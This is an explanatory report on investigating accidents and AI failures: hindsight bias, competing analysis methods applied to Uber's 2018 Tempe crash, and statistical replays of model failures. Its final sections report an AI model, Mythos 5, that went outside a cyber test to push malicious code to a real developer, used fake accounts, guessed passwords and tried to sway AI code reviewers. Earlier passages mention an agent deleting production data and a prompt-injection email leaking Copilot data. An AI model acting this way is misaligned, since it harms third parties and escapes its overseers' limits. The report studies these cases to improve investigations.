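Students in Israel read a short description of an event they were unlikely to know about, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group did not learn the result. Each of four other groups read the same passage with one of four possible results added as fact, so three of the groups were misinformed. Everyone then estimated how likely each result had been, given the information in the passage. These are the average estimates from one set of 100 students:

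| Result | Estimate by students not told any result | Estimate by students told this result |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. The estimate was higher in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In a second experiment, he told students to answer as they would have without knowing the result, and the average difference was still 9.2 points. In a third, students who knew a result had to guess the answers of students who did not, and they overestimated how likely the result had seemed to those students.

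Knowing the result also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students rated this highly relevant if they believed the British had won, but not if they believed the Gurkhas had won. An investigator reading old emails after an accident may similarly see a clear warning in a sentence that nobody had reason to notice at the time.

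Fischhoff reported that hindsight affected the odds most for the least likely results, which would make it a particular problem with rare accidents. Some of that pattern may be statistical noise, because he used the same initial estimates to calculate both the starting odds and the change. The least likely result also had an average initial estimate of 6.3 per cent, so the experiments provide little evidence about events with a chance of one in a million.

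Attempts to replicate the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, a 2021 study by Chen and colleagues with 890 participants, found a fairly large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias* (2025), by Seda and colleagues, reports a study of 431 Brazilians that found no significant difference in its planned analysis, though an exploratory analysis combining all the comparisons suggested a small effect of 0.12.

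### Outcome bias

The evidence is firmer for a related tendency, outcome bias, in which people judge a decision by its result even when they know what the risks were. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students about a doctor who decided to go ahead with a heart operation. The operation would relieve the patient's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students gave the decision an average of 0.85 if the patient lived and −0.05 if he died.

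In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and found a larger effect. It appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count. Experts show the bias too. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) gave anaesthetists pairs of case summaries that differed only in how badly the patient was hurt. The anaesthetists were about 30 per cent more likely to call the care substandard when the injury was severe.

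Reviewers should still consider outcomes. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result can be evidence about what a decision-maker knew, if the person judging the decision does not already know that. It can also be evidence about the risk, as the loss of Challenger was. But that loss could not show what NASA's managers ought to have believed the day before the launch. Investigators needed earlier evidence for that, such as the eroded O-rings.

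### "Anyone should have known"

Hindsight and outcome bias both push reviewers towards blaming people for missing the obvious. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a group of Italian earthquake experts who assessed the danger to the city of L'Aquila six days before an earthquake killed about 300 people. In 2012 a court sentenced the group to six years in prison for failing to warn the public. An appeal court later acquitted the six scientists. Hindsight may not fully explain the original verdict, because prosecutors had accused the group of false reassurance, not of failing to predict the earthquake.

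People responsible for a bad result may make the opposite mistake. In a stock-market game described in *I couldn't have seen it coming* (Mark, Boburka and colleagues, 2003), players whose chosen stock crashed rated the crash as less foreseeable than their opponents and observers did. The researchers found no such difference when the stock soared. A game with hypothetical shares differs greatly from an accident inquiry, but it suggests that a company's own reviewers may underestimate how foreseeable an accident was and that its critics may overestimate it.

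A company could check whether its staff should have acted on a warning by asking people who do not know the outcome. For OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026, an outside reviewer could mix the security team's notes from that day with notes on 30 alerts that came to nothing, remove the dates, and ask experienced security staff at other companies which alerts would have made them stop the test. If most picked the 27 June alert, it would be fair to say that the team should have stopped the test. If they picked it no more often than the others, OpenAI would have a much better case for saying that the warning was clear only afterwards. The staff consulted could not have read about the break-in, and finding such people might be the hardest part.

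Another reason not to excuse everyone is that a reviewer who calls an incident "unforeseeable" may learn little from it. A reviewer who calls it "obvious in retrospect" may learn just as little. Fischhoff warns that people who underestimate how much the past surprised them have little reason to change the beliefs that led to the surprise.

### Reconstructing what people could see

Dekker proposes five steps for getting back to the point of view of the people involved:

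1. Set out the events in the language of the people doing the work, avoiding psychological terms.
2. If necessary, divide them into episodes.
3. Work out what the system was doing in each episode and what data were available.
4. Identify people's goals, knowledge and focus of attention, and so which of those data they could have noticed.
5. Only then describe what happened in general terms, linking each conclusion to the evidence.

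The distinction between the third and fourth steps is the most useful part. After the Cali crash, the aircraft's manufacturer listed the instruments that would have shown the crew they were turning the wrong way. Dekker replies that the list proves the data were available, but doesn't prove that a busy crew could have observed them or explain why this crew did not.

Suppose the robotaxi company blames the raincoat accident on a remote operator who failed to follow its wet-weather procedure by taking the car off the road. A reconstruction of the last few minutes might look like this:

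| Time | Information available | What the operator could see | What she was doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:38 | Rain passes the limit in the procedure | A small icon on a page she had not opened | Guiding another car round a lorry |
| 15:40 | The software wavers between "sign" and "unknown object" | Nothing, because only the car's log records this | Still guiding the other car |
| 15:41 | The car issues a low-visibility alert | One of ten amber alerts on her screen | Answering the oldest alert first, as trained |

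She did not follow the procedure, but from her seat she had little sign that it applied. The company could fix that by making the car pull over automatically in heavy rain. If most other operators had also missed the icon on wet days, her mistake was normal behaviour.

The time people need to understand a problem also matters. After birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 in 2009, the captain landed on the Hudson River. According to Psych Safety, simulated flights could get back to LaGuardia Airport, but they crashed once investigators added a realistic delay of 35 seconds for the crew to work out what had happened.

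### Blameless reviews in software

Software companies have adapted these ideas to investigate outages. In 2012 John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, described a "blameless" review in which engineers could explain what they had done, seen and expected without fear of punishment. Reviewers assume that an engineer who took down a website had a reason for each command they typed. They look for that reason, then change the tools or information that made the command seem safe.

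The software engineer Lorin Hochstein applies this to current incidents. In 2026, people on Twitter discussed an incident at eMudhra, a company that issues digital certificates, and argued about the export of secret keys from the hardware that protects them. In *Constraints and production pressure at eMudhra*, a post on his blog Surfing Complexity, Hochstein looks instead at the constraints on the company's engineers and how these influenced their decisions in the moment.

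Outsiders can be much less forgiving. The founder of PocketOS reported that an AI agent had destroyed the company's production data and then "confessed in writing". In *Flipping the bozo bit on flips the learning off* (2026), Hochstein describes how many readers decided that the founder was a fool, and connects this reaction to "distancing through differencing". An engineer who thinks only a fool could lose data this way has no reason to check what their own agent is allowed to delete.

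Blameless reviews can go wrong if people are so careful not to accuse anyone that they leave out decisions. The next engineer learns nothing from "the configuration changed." OpenAI did better in its account of its flattering ChatGPT update, where it said that it had overridden its testers' doubts and explained why, without naming an employee.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. The person protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to handle a situation they did not understand. The safety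 driver in Uber's fatal 2018 collision is a well-known example involving AI.

People who supervise a system that works correctly most of the time make poor safeguards, according to JOLT Digest, published by a Harvard law journal. They stop paying close attention, so they are least able to react at "the edge case moment" when the system fails.

The problem gets worse as failures become rarer. Suppose the pharmacy chain hires a pharmacist to approve every answer its chatbot drafts, at 200 an hour, and one draft in 10,000 is dangerous. She has 18 seconds for each answer and will see a dangerous one about once in 50 hours of work. If she misses it, the company can say that a qualified professional approved the advice. But if the company also calls the failure extremely rare, it is admitting that she was looking for the kind of mistake people are worst at catching. The company could test how well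 she works as a safeguard by slipping known dangerous answers into her queue and counting how many she stops.

### Can investigators treat a model as an operator?

AI agents now do work that people used to do, so investigators might try to reconstruct an agent's point of view as they would a pilot's. Woods and Cook's account of limited attention and knowledge explicitly includes machines that solve problems. In some ways a model is easier to study than a person, because a company can log all of the model's input. The pharmacy chatbot's answer fitted the shortened conversation it had received, and an investigator who read only the full conversation would miss that.

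This approach also discourages weak remedies. Paradies (2025), writing for a company that sells root cause analysis training, compares the usual responses to AI failures, such as retraining a model or adding rules, with the usual responses to human error. A company that retrains a model without finding out why it failed is treating the model the way managers who hold the old view treat a careless employee.

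The case against applying the new view to AI agents starts with the assumption behind local rationality, that people do not come to work to do a bad job. Dekker can assume this because investigators know a good deal about what people want, but they know much less about models. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), Hochstein argues that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in pursued their goals in ways no human colleague would, and expects more capable agents to resemble "alien minds". An investigator who asks what a reasonable person would have done in the agent's place may attribute to it a motive it never had.

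A model can also give different answers to the same input, so what seems to explain one answer may not explain the next. The model's own account may be unreliable too. An agent that writes a confession after deleting a database has the outcome in its input, much as Fischhoff's students had been told the outcome.

In METR's inquiry at OpenAI, the agents' messages revealed the false belief behind their attack, but the AI agents that helped read them were often drawn into the attackers' point of view. Aviation investigators try to get "inside the tunnel" with the people involved, in the words of the Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand's *Perspective taking*, but they also have to return to an outside view.

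The sensible compromise is for investigators to reconstruct all of a model's inputs but treat any account of its reasons as a guess that needs testing. They should apply the new view in full to the people who chose the model's tools, permissions and training. Otherwise, a company could shift the blame from those people to a "rogue" agent that nobody can sue or dismiss.

### Does removing blame remove accountability?

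The main objection to the new view is that it excuses people. If every decision made sense to the person who made it, then so did an executive's decision to ignore a safety team because a competitor was about to launch. The objection is particularly strong in AI, where the people with the most influence over a system may be wealthy managers rather than overworked pilots.

Explaining a decision does not justify it. An investigator can find an executive's choice understandable given the launch date, and a court can still find it negligent.

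Dekker presents punishing people and learning from failure as competing aims, since people who fear punishment may withhold information. One inquiry cannot easily serve both aims, so the transport sector holds separate ones. US law bars claimants from using the NTSB's accident reports, including its conclusions about probable cause, as evidence in lawsuits for damages. They can still use its investigators' separate factual reports, and police and courts can gather their own evidence.

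An AI company that investigates itself has no such separation, because the same managers may decide what its engineers learn and what its lawyers admit. An independent investigator could keep engineers' explanations confidential while leaving the logs available to a court. The injured child's family could then use the robotaxi's detection logs without needing the remote operator's candid account of which alerts everyone on her shift ignored.

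## Do different methods explain the same accident differently?

Investigators who apply different methods to the same accident name different causes and may recommend different fixes. The public record of a 2018 death in Arizona is detailed enough to test each method on the same facts.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

At 9.58 pm on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving software hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. The road was dry and most of the nearby streetlights were working. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the software.

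NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | How it responded |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Predicted no conflict with the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Assumed it would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle, then an unknown object and a vehicle by turns | Predicted that it would stay still or travel along the next lane |
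| 2.6 | A bicycle | Made the same two predictions |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer round it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's lane | Detected an emergency but held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | A bicycle in the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was walking steadily across the road. The NTSB wrote that Uber's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could sometimes predict that someone would cross away from a junction, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

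Uber had delayed emergency braking by one second because it was worried about false alarms. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the software did not alert her. If the braking the software was allowed to use could no longer prevent a crash, it would not brake hard to soften the impact. The Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk. Volvo's system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

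The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, including about five of the last six seconds before the crash. Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager, and about five months earlier it had stopped putting a second employee in each car. It filmed the operators but rarely checked the videos. Arizona did not require companies to submit a safety plan before testing, and submitting a safety self-assessment to the federal government was voluntary.

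The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

Uber could reasonably have argued that the accident was rare. Its cars had driven that 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles, and ten years of crash records listed no injured pedestrians on that stretch of road. But people crossing outside a crosswalk were not rare. Uber's operators told NTSB that they met them while testing ("routinely" in one part of NTSB's account, "occasionally" in another). At one encounter per 1,000 loops, the fleet would already have had about 50 on this route. Before the crash, Uber had even used motorised dummies to train operators to look out for jaywalkers, so hindsight bias cannot explain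 why the danger looks foreseeable.

### Four explanations

The four analysts below are imaginary, but they all use NTSB's facts.

A root cause analyst might start by asking why the car did not brake in time. The software failed to predict Herzberg's path because it kept discarding her earlier positions and Uber's engineers had not designed it to expect people crossing between junctions. The analyst can stop there, since engineers know how to fix both faults. Uber did fix them, and in its simulation the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and prevented the crash.

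In this chain, "a pedestrian outside a crosswalk" is a gap in the design and therefore part of the root cause. If a colleague started instead by asking why Herzberg was in the road, the chain would lead to the methamphetamine in her blood, or to a decorative brick path on the central reservation that looked like a walkway. Her presence in the road would then be the failure to explain, and the software may not appear in the chain at all.

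A Swiss cheese analyst would treat Herzberg's crossing as the hazard and look for the defences that should have prevented harm. There could have been six: the software's predictions, its emergency braking, the Volvo's braking, the operator, a second operator and supervisors' checks of the videos. If each failed independently one time in ten, all six would fail together one time in a million. But Uber had removed or disabled two of them, seldom used the video checks, and had designed the emergency braking not to act in a case like this. That left the software's predictions and one operator, which would fail together one time in 100. These failure rates are invented, but they show how an analyst who counted all six defences could mistake a badly defended system for an unlucky one.

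A CAST analyst might define the hazard as a test car coming too close to a person on the road. That definition applies whether or not the person is on a crosswalk, so crossing elsewhere is an ordinary condition that the controls should have covered. The analyst would then ask why each controller's picture of the situation was wrong. Uber's managers thought a simpler tablet allowed one employee to do the work of two, and they had little feedback on whether operators were watching the road.

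The CAST analyst would also notice that Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers but did not properly design its software to handle them. Somebody in the company knew about the danger, and the analyst would ask why that knowledge had not shaped the design. An engineer who follows a single chain of "why" questions through the software could easily miss this mismatch between the training and the software.

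An investigator who takes the new view would ask why watching television had seemed safe to the operator. She had completed the loop 73 times with the software driving, and Uber had given her an award for her performance. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation. Although Uber checked infrequently, it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year, so replacing her would probably not have solved the problem.

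The investigator might also question whether an attentive operator could have prevented the crash. NTSB calculated that one would have had two to four seconds to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. The Tempe police had also concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided it. In *Death By Uber Part 2*, Green objects that the police judged someone supervising a self-driving car using data about normal drivers. If Green is right, telling operators to pay attention is an even weaker safeguard than it seems.

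On the new view, "a pedestrian outside a crosswalk" has the same fault as "human error", because it compares Herzberg's behaviour with a rule instead of explaining why she crossed there. She was on or near what looked like a brick path, and the nearest crosswalk was more than 100 metres away. The NTSB thought drugs had possibly impaired her judgement, but after the crash the city replaced the bricks with rocks, which would discourage sober people from crossing there too.

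### The methods side by side

All four analysts could find the gap in Uber's software, but they would treat the improbable part of the accident differently. The costs in this table are rough judgements.

| | Root cause analysis | Swiss cheese model | CAST | New view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a cause | A fault or event in a chain leading to the harm | A weakness in a defence | An inadequate control, and the reasons for it | The conditions that made an action seem sensible |
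| Where the analysis stops | At something the organisation can fix | At the latent conditions behind each hole | When the analyst has examined every controller in the diagram | When people's actions make sense from their position |
| How it handles an improbable event | May accept it as the cause | Treats it as the hazard, but may put the alignment of holes down to chance | Treats it as a condition the controls should cover | Asks how likely it seemed to people at the time |
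| Cost | Low | Low, or moderate if analysts test how defences fail together | High | Moderate to high, because it needs interviews and a detailed reconstruction |
| Main weakness | One chain can hide the others | Gives little help in finding the holes | Does not rank causes by likelihood | Can find a reason for almost any action |

Root cause analysis makes it easiest to accept rarity as the explanation, because an analyst can end the causal chain at "pedestrian crossed unexpectedly" and be left with nothing to fix. That is a careless use of the method, and a careless analyst could misuse any of the others too.

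### Eight methods and one set of facts

Researchers have made a similar comparison using eight methods. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2019), in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, wanted to recommend one for a proposed British body that would investigate road accidents. They applied all eight to the Uber collision:

| Method | How it works | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | Links decisions and events at every level from equipment to government | 39 decisions, actions and events, from missing international standards to the operator's phone |
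| CAST | Examines controls and feedback | Failures at every level, mainly of control |
| Fault tree | Works back from the collision through combinations of causes | Herzberg's choice of crossing place, disabled braking and late intervention, which all had to coincide |
| HFACS | Sorts failures into categories based on the Swiss cheese model | An overloaded operator and a failure to identify risky behaviour in the test programme |
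| Bow-tie | Sets out threats, defences and consequences | Six threats, each with a defence that did not work |
| FRAM | Looks for ordinary variations that combine badly | Seven of 13 functions outside their normal range |
| EAST | Maps networks of people, tasks and information | 22 of 61 points in the networks working poorly |
| STEP | Plots each participant's actions on a timeline | The order of events from the garage to the emergency call |

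The methods also treat Herzberg's crossing differently. The HFACS analysis classifies her failure to use the crosswalk as a "decision error", under "unsafe acts". The fault tree gives causes for the crossing itself: drugs, the brick path, small unlit signs and the direct route to a homeless shelter.

Stanton and colleagues recommended AcciMap. Only AcciMap and CAST covered all six levels of the road system, and AcciMap satisfied six of seven principles of accident causation, more than any other method. This result carries less weight because the principles came from Jens Rasmussen, who also created AcciMap, and because the researchers themselves judged how practical each method was. However, Stanton had helped create the version of EAST in the comparison and did not recommend it, so the recommendation was not simply self-promotion.

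A bigger limitation is that the researchers had to work from news stories and NTSB's short preliminary report. They described the road as unlit and recommended better lighting, but NTSB later found that the streetlights would have let an operator see Herzberg. Their CAST analysis found few problems with feedback, but according to NTSB's final report, supervisors had videos of their operators and rarely watched them.

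None of the eight written analyses mentions that Uber designed its software without considering jaywalkers. The researchers knew that the software had trouble classifying Herzberg, but not that a design decision had made this trouble so dangerous. That decision is the strongest evidence against calling the accident a fluke, and the NTSB knew about it because Uber gave investigators its data and explained its design. For this accident, access to the company's evidence mattered more than the choice of method.

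### How far analysts agree

Two analysts using the same method can also disagree, which makes comparisons between methods hard to interpret. Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter (2012), in *Systems-based accident analysis methods*, studied the drowning of six students and their teacher on a gorge walk in New Zealand. Separate analysts used AcciMap, HFACS and STAMP, and their results differed significantly, but some of the differences may have come from the analysts rather than the methods. Salmon and colleagues recommended AcciMap with a standard list of failure types added, which should help analysts describe the same failure in the same way.

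*Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis* (Underwood and Waterson, 2013) compares three methods using a 2007 train derailment at Grayrigg, England, which killed one passenger. The train derailed at a set of points, the movable rails that switch trains between tracks, after parts holding the rails in position failed. A manager had volunteered to combine two inspections and then forgot to check the points. Restricted access to the track and a shortage of staff had contributed to his decision to combine the inspections, so his lapse alone doesn't fully explain the accident.

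Underwood and Waterson analysed the same accident with AcciMap, STAMP and the ATSB's investigation model, which is based on the Swiss cheese model. They concluded that all three methods took account of the whole system. STAMP reflected systems theory most clearly, while the other two produced more concise diagrams. They wrote that the Swiss cheese model "remains a viable model for accident analysis", despite critics who call it too simple. Their study is good evidence that analysts can find organisational causes with a well-developed version of the model, but weaker evidence that ordinary users would find them, because the official report they worked from already described those causes.

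*Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four published analyses, two using AcciMap and two using STAMP, of the 2014 sinking of the Sewol, a South Korean ferry, which killed more than 300 people. The causes in the two STAMP analyses overlapped by 65 per cent, and those in the two AcciMap analyses by 38 per cent. The overlap between an AcciMap analysis and a STAMP analysis was as low as 8 per cent.

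Suppose two analysts each list 20 causes, and overlap is the share of all the listed causes that appear on both lists. An overlap of 65 per cent would mean that they had about 16 causes in common, 38 per cent about 11, and 8 per cent about three. A reader who saw only one list might therefore miss most of the causes on the other.

Filho and colleagues suggest that a more structured method such as STAMP makes results more reliable. That is plausible, but they had only one pair of analyses for each method, and two unusually similar analysts could have produced the higher figure. They also treat overlap between the methods as a measure of validity (whether a method finds the real causes). This is questionable because two methods could both be right about different parts of an accident, or could agree and both be wrong, for example if both analysts believed a company that called its accident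 an edge case.

A more recent experiment gives less reason to prefer either method. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues compared AcciMap, CAST and a newer method called AcciNet, and found no meaningful difference in how consistent analysts were with their own earlier results. The Sewol figures measure agreement between different people, so the two findings are compatible, but the experiment suggests that a method's structure alone may not make an analyst consistent.

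The simplest precaution for an AI company is to have two people analyse a serious incident separately before they compare findings. If one blames an unusual input and the other finds a gap in the tests, the company learns that the first explanation was incomplete. Two analyses would cost roughly twice as much as one, so few companies would do this for minor complaints.

### Does any method prevent more accidents?

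The researchers compared diagrams, lists of causes and recommendations, but none of them measured whether organisations had fewer accidents after adopting a method. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues write that further research must show that AcciMap, CAST and similar methods work before people can use them with confidence. Kellogg and colleagues had made much the same complaint about root cause analysis in hospitals.

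A direct test would be slow because serious accidents are uncommon. Suppose 100 companies each have one serious accident a year, half of them use CAST and half use the five whys, and CAST prevents a fifth of accidents. After a year, researchers would expect 40 accidents in the CAST group and 50 in the other, a gap that chance could easily produce. They would need about seven years of records for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to assign the methods at random, because companies that choose a more demanding method may be more careful in other ways.

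AI companies could run a faster test on their more common failures. The pharmacy chain could sort its chatbot complaints into 200 types, randomly assign half to analysts using CAST and half to analysts using the five whys, and count the complaints it received of each type over the next three months. The results might not apply to rare and serious accidents, because there are far fewer of them to count. Uber's records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its self-driving test cars, but none in which a car hit a pedestrian.

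## How can investigators test whether a model's failure was a fluke?

A company whose language model has failed can often run a replay. It restores the conversation as it stood just before the failure, runs the same model from that point a few hundred times and counts how often it fails again. This can give investigators a measurement in place of an argument about bad luck. Investigators of the crash in Tempe could simulate it but could not repeat it.

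### Where chance comes in

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it calculates the probability of every possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. This random choice, called sampling, is why two people can ask the same question and get different answers. If the pharmacy's chatbot gives unsafe advice in 1.5 per cent of its replies to a certain question, sampling determines which customers receive it.

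The 1.5 per cent rate comes not from sampling but from the model's training, which sets its probabilities, and from the pharmacy's instructions, tools and filters, which affect the model's input and which answers reach customers. The customer who ended up in hospital was unlucky compared with someone who asked the same thing a minute later, but if enough people ask, somebody will get the bad answer. Engineers can switch sampling off, so the software always picks the most probable token. The same input then produces nearly the same answer every time, and the only luck left is in what customers happen to ask.

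The chance of a failure in any conversation is the chance that a particular situation arises multiplied by the chance that the model fails in it. Calling a failure an "edge case" is a claim that the situation is rare. Investigators can replay the situation to measure how often the model fails in it.

Suppose two pharmacies have chatbots that each give dangerous advice once in 100,000 conversations. At the first pharmacy, the situation that leads to the failures comes up once in 90,000 conversations, and the chatbot fails in it nine times out of ten. At the second, the situation comes up in every tenth conversation, and the chatbot fails in it once in 10,000 times. Replaying the situation 200 times would produce about 180 failures at the first pharmacy and, 98 per cent of the time, none at the second. The first company's engineers can therefore reproduce the defect easily, while the second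 company has a small error rate in an ordinary situation and needs its logs more than a replay.

### Counting the failures

If a model fails in three of 200 runs, its estimated failure rate is 1.5 per cent. Another 200 runs would probably give a slightly different figure, so investigators should also report a 95 per cent interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate at least 95 times in 100. Here the interval is about 0.3 to 4.3 per cent, or roughly one failure in 300 runs to one in 23.

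Investigators can easily read too much into a replay without failures. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 clean runs would still be about 5 per cent (0.99³⁰⁰), so a result of none in 300 is consistent with a rate of up to about 1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, investigators can estimate this upper limit by dividing three by the number of clean runs. They would need 30,000 clean runs to rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence. An engineer who tries the customer's question five times, gets five good answers and writes "could not reproduce" has learned almost nothing about how often the failure occurs.

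When investigators replay a conversation to measure how often the model fails, they should leave the original failure out of the count, because they chose that conversation for having failed. They also need to decide beforehand what counts as a failure and where in the conversation to start. Suppose an AI agent reaches a tempting shortcut in one run in five, and takes it in nine of every ten of those runs. Replays that start at the shortcut will give a failure rate of 90 per cent, and replays that start at the beginning of the task will give 18 per cent. Both figures are correct, so a company that quotes either one has to say where its runs began.

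### Choosing what to change

Investigators look for a cause by changing one condition and running the model again. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, provides a list of conditions to try. It sorts the possible causes of an incident into three groups and matches each group to the records that would reveal it. The pharmacy examples here are not from the paper.

| Kind of factor | What it covers | Example at the pharmacy | Records needed |
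|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training data, learning methods, standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to users and tools | A program shortens long conversations | System documents, change logs, logs from each component |
| Contextual | The task, the tools and the information available | The customer bought her tablets elsewhere | Her messages, retrieved documents, tool errors |
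| Cognitive | Errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | The chatbot answers without asking about other medicines | The model's written reasoning, answers and actions |

In the framework, "cognitive" errors are visible errors in what an agent does, and the term does not imply that a model thinks like a person. These errors are closest to the harm, but they arise from system and contextual factors. A company that blames an edge case has named a contextual factor but has not identified the system factors or the cognitive errors.

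The records matter because different errors can look the same from outside. In 2025 researchers reported that a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal confidential data. The model may have mistaken the commands hidden in the email for its user's request, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Ezell and colleagues point out that public advisories left both possibilities open. Investigators would need the model's reasoning and the text it received to tell which happened.

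In the pharmacy case, investigators could restore the deleted details to the conversation and change nothing else. If failures fell from 30 in 200 runs to 3 in 200, they would have good evidence that shortening the conversation had caused most of the failures. Smaller effects take far more runs to detect, and distinguishing reliably between failure rates of 3 and 1.5 per cent would take about 1,500 runs of each version. An investigator who tries 20 irrelevant changes should expect about one to pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance, so any promising result needs a second set of runs.

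Changing one thing at a time can also miss a real cause. If either of two faults is enough to cause the failure, removing just one makes no difference, and an investigator who tests them separately will wrongly conclude that neither matters.

### A replay by the UK AI Security Institute

The most detailed public replay of an AI incident concerns a test that went wrong at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models. In July 2026, AISI was measuring how well models could hack into simulated networks. It deliberately gave them access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond its exercise and tried to get malicious code into the software project of a real person unconnected to the test. It also used fake accounts to press for approval. The developer refused the code, according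 to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI (2026) wrote that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

During the attack, Mythos 5 had described the project's maintainer as a simulated character. If that was an honest mistake in a confusing test, a similar incident might never happen elsewhere. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated whether it was.

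The original run was too long for the model to take in at once, so software had periodically replaced the earlier work with a summary. The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from a summary written when the model was about to submit the code. A simulator generated the responses of the outside world, and nothing reached the internet. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person or that the internet was real. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

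| Possible explanation | Test | Result for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| It lacked evidence that the maintainer was real | Add all 16 clarifications | It continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs |
| It could not tell that the attack was harmful | Ask it directly | With about four clarifications, it usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope |
| The evidence pointed to a simulation | Examine the reasons it gave when asked | Many were invalid, and all the invalid ones favoured a simulation |
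| It was not capable enough to weigh the evidence | Compare less capable Anthropic models | They gave fewer invalid reasons |
| The failure was peculiar to this exercise | Try 100 other simulated scenarios | It tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs |

The evidence weakened all of these explanations. The model attacked in all 25 runs, so the true rate under those conditions is very likely above 89 per cent. The researchers had also removed words such as "persona" and "sim" from the summary, which had wrongly described real people as simulated. Removing those words should have made an attack less likely.

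Some of the invalid reasons resemble mistakes that human investigators make. In 90 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 21 per cent, it cited the fact that the project's subject matched the theme of the exercise. It had found the project by searching for that theme, so the match was not evidence.

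When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in only three of 25 runs (12 per cent, with an interval of about 3 to 31 per cent). Järviniemi and colleagues stress that it still sometimes attacked, and that rate is far too high for a safeguard. But the ban prevented most attacks, while 16 facts about the maintainer had prevented none. An engineer could use that result, but a report that simply called the incident a misunderstanding would not have included it.

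The 25 out of 25 result comes from runs that started when an attack was already under way, and the researchers counted preparations as well as completed actions, so it does not mean that Mythos 5 nearly always attacks strangers. The 100 scenarios also began after earlier attempts at the task had failed. The original tests are a better guide to the rate when runs start from the beginning. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent (with an interval of roughly 10 to 36 per cent). However, these runs used different exercises, so they were not true repeats.

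AISI's mistakes contributed too. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes exercises in which faulty instructions prohibited access to the network needed for the intended solution. In seven of ten such runs, Mythos 5 tried to attack that network anyway. AISI was therefore investigating its own test's failure as well as that of Anthropic's model, and it worked closely with Anthropic. It is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

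### Anthropic's replays

Anthropic's assessment of the same event covered the attack on the maintainer's project and the other eight runs. XenoSpectrum reports that in six of those eight, the model repeatedly guessed at a password for the evaluation computer, and in five it tried to influence AI systems that might review its code. It also reports that attacks were less common when a model recognised the harm early, but that models almost never stopped an attack once they had begun. This is another reason to replay a run from several starting points.

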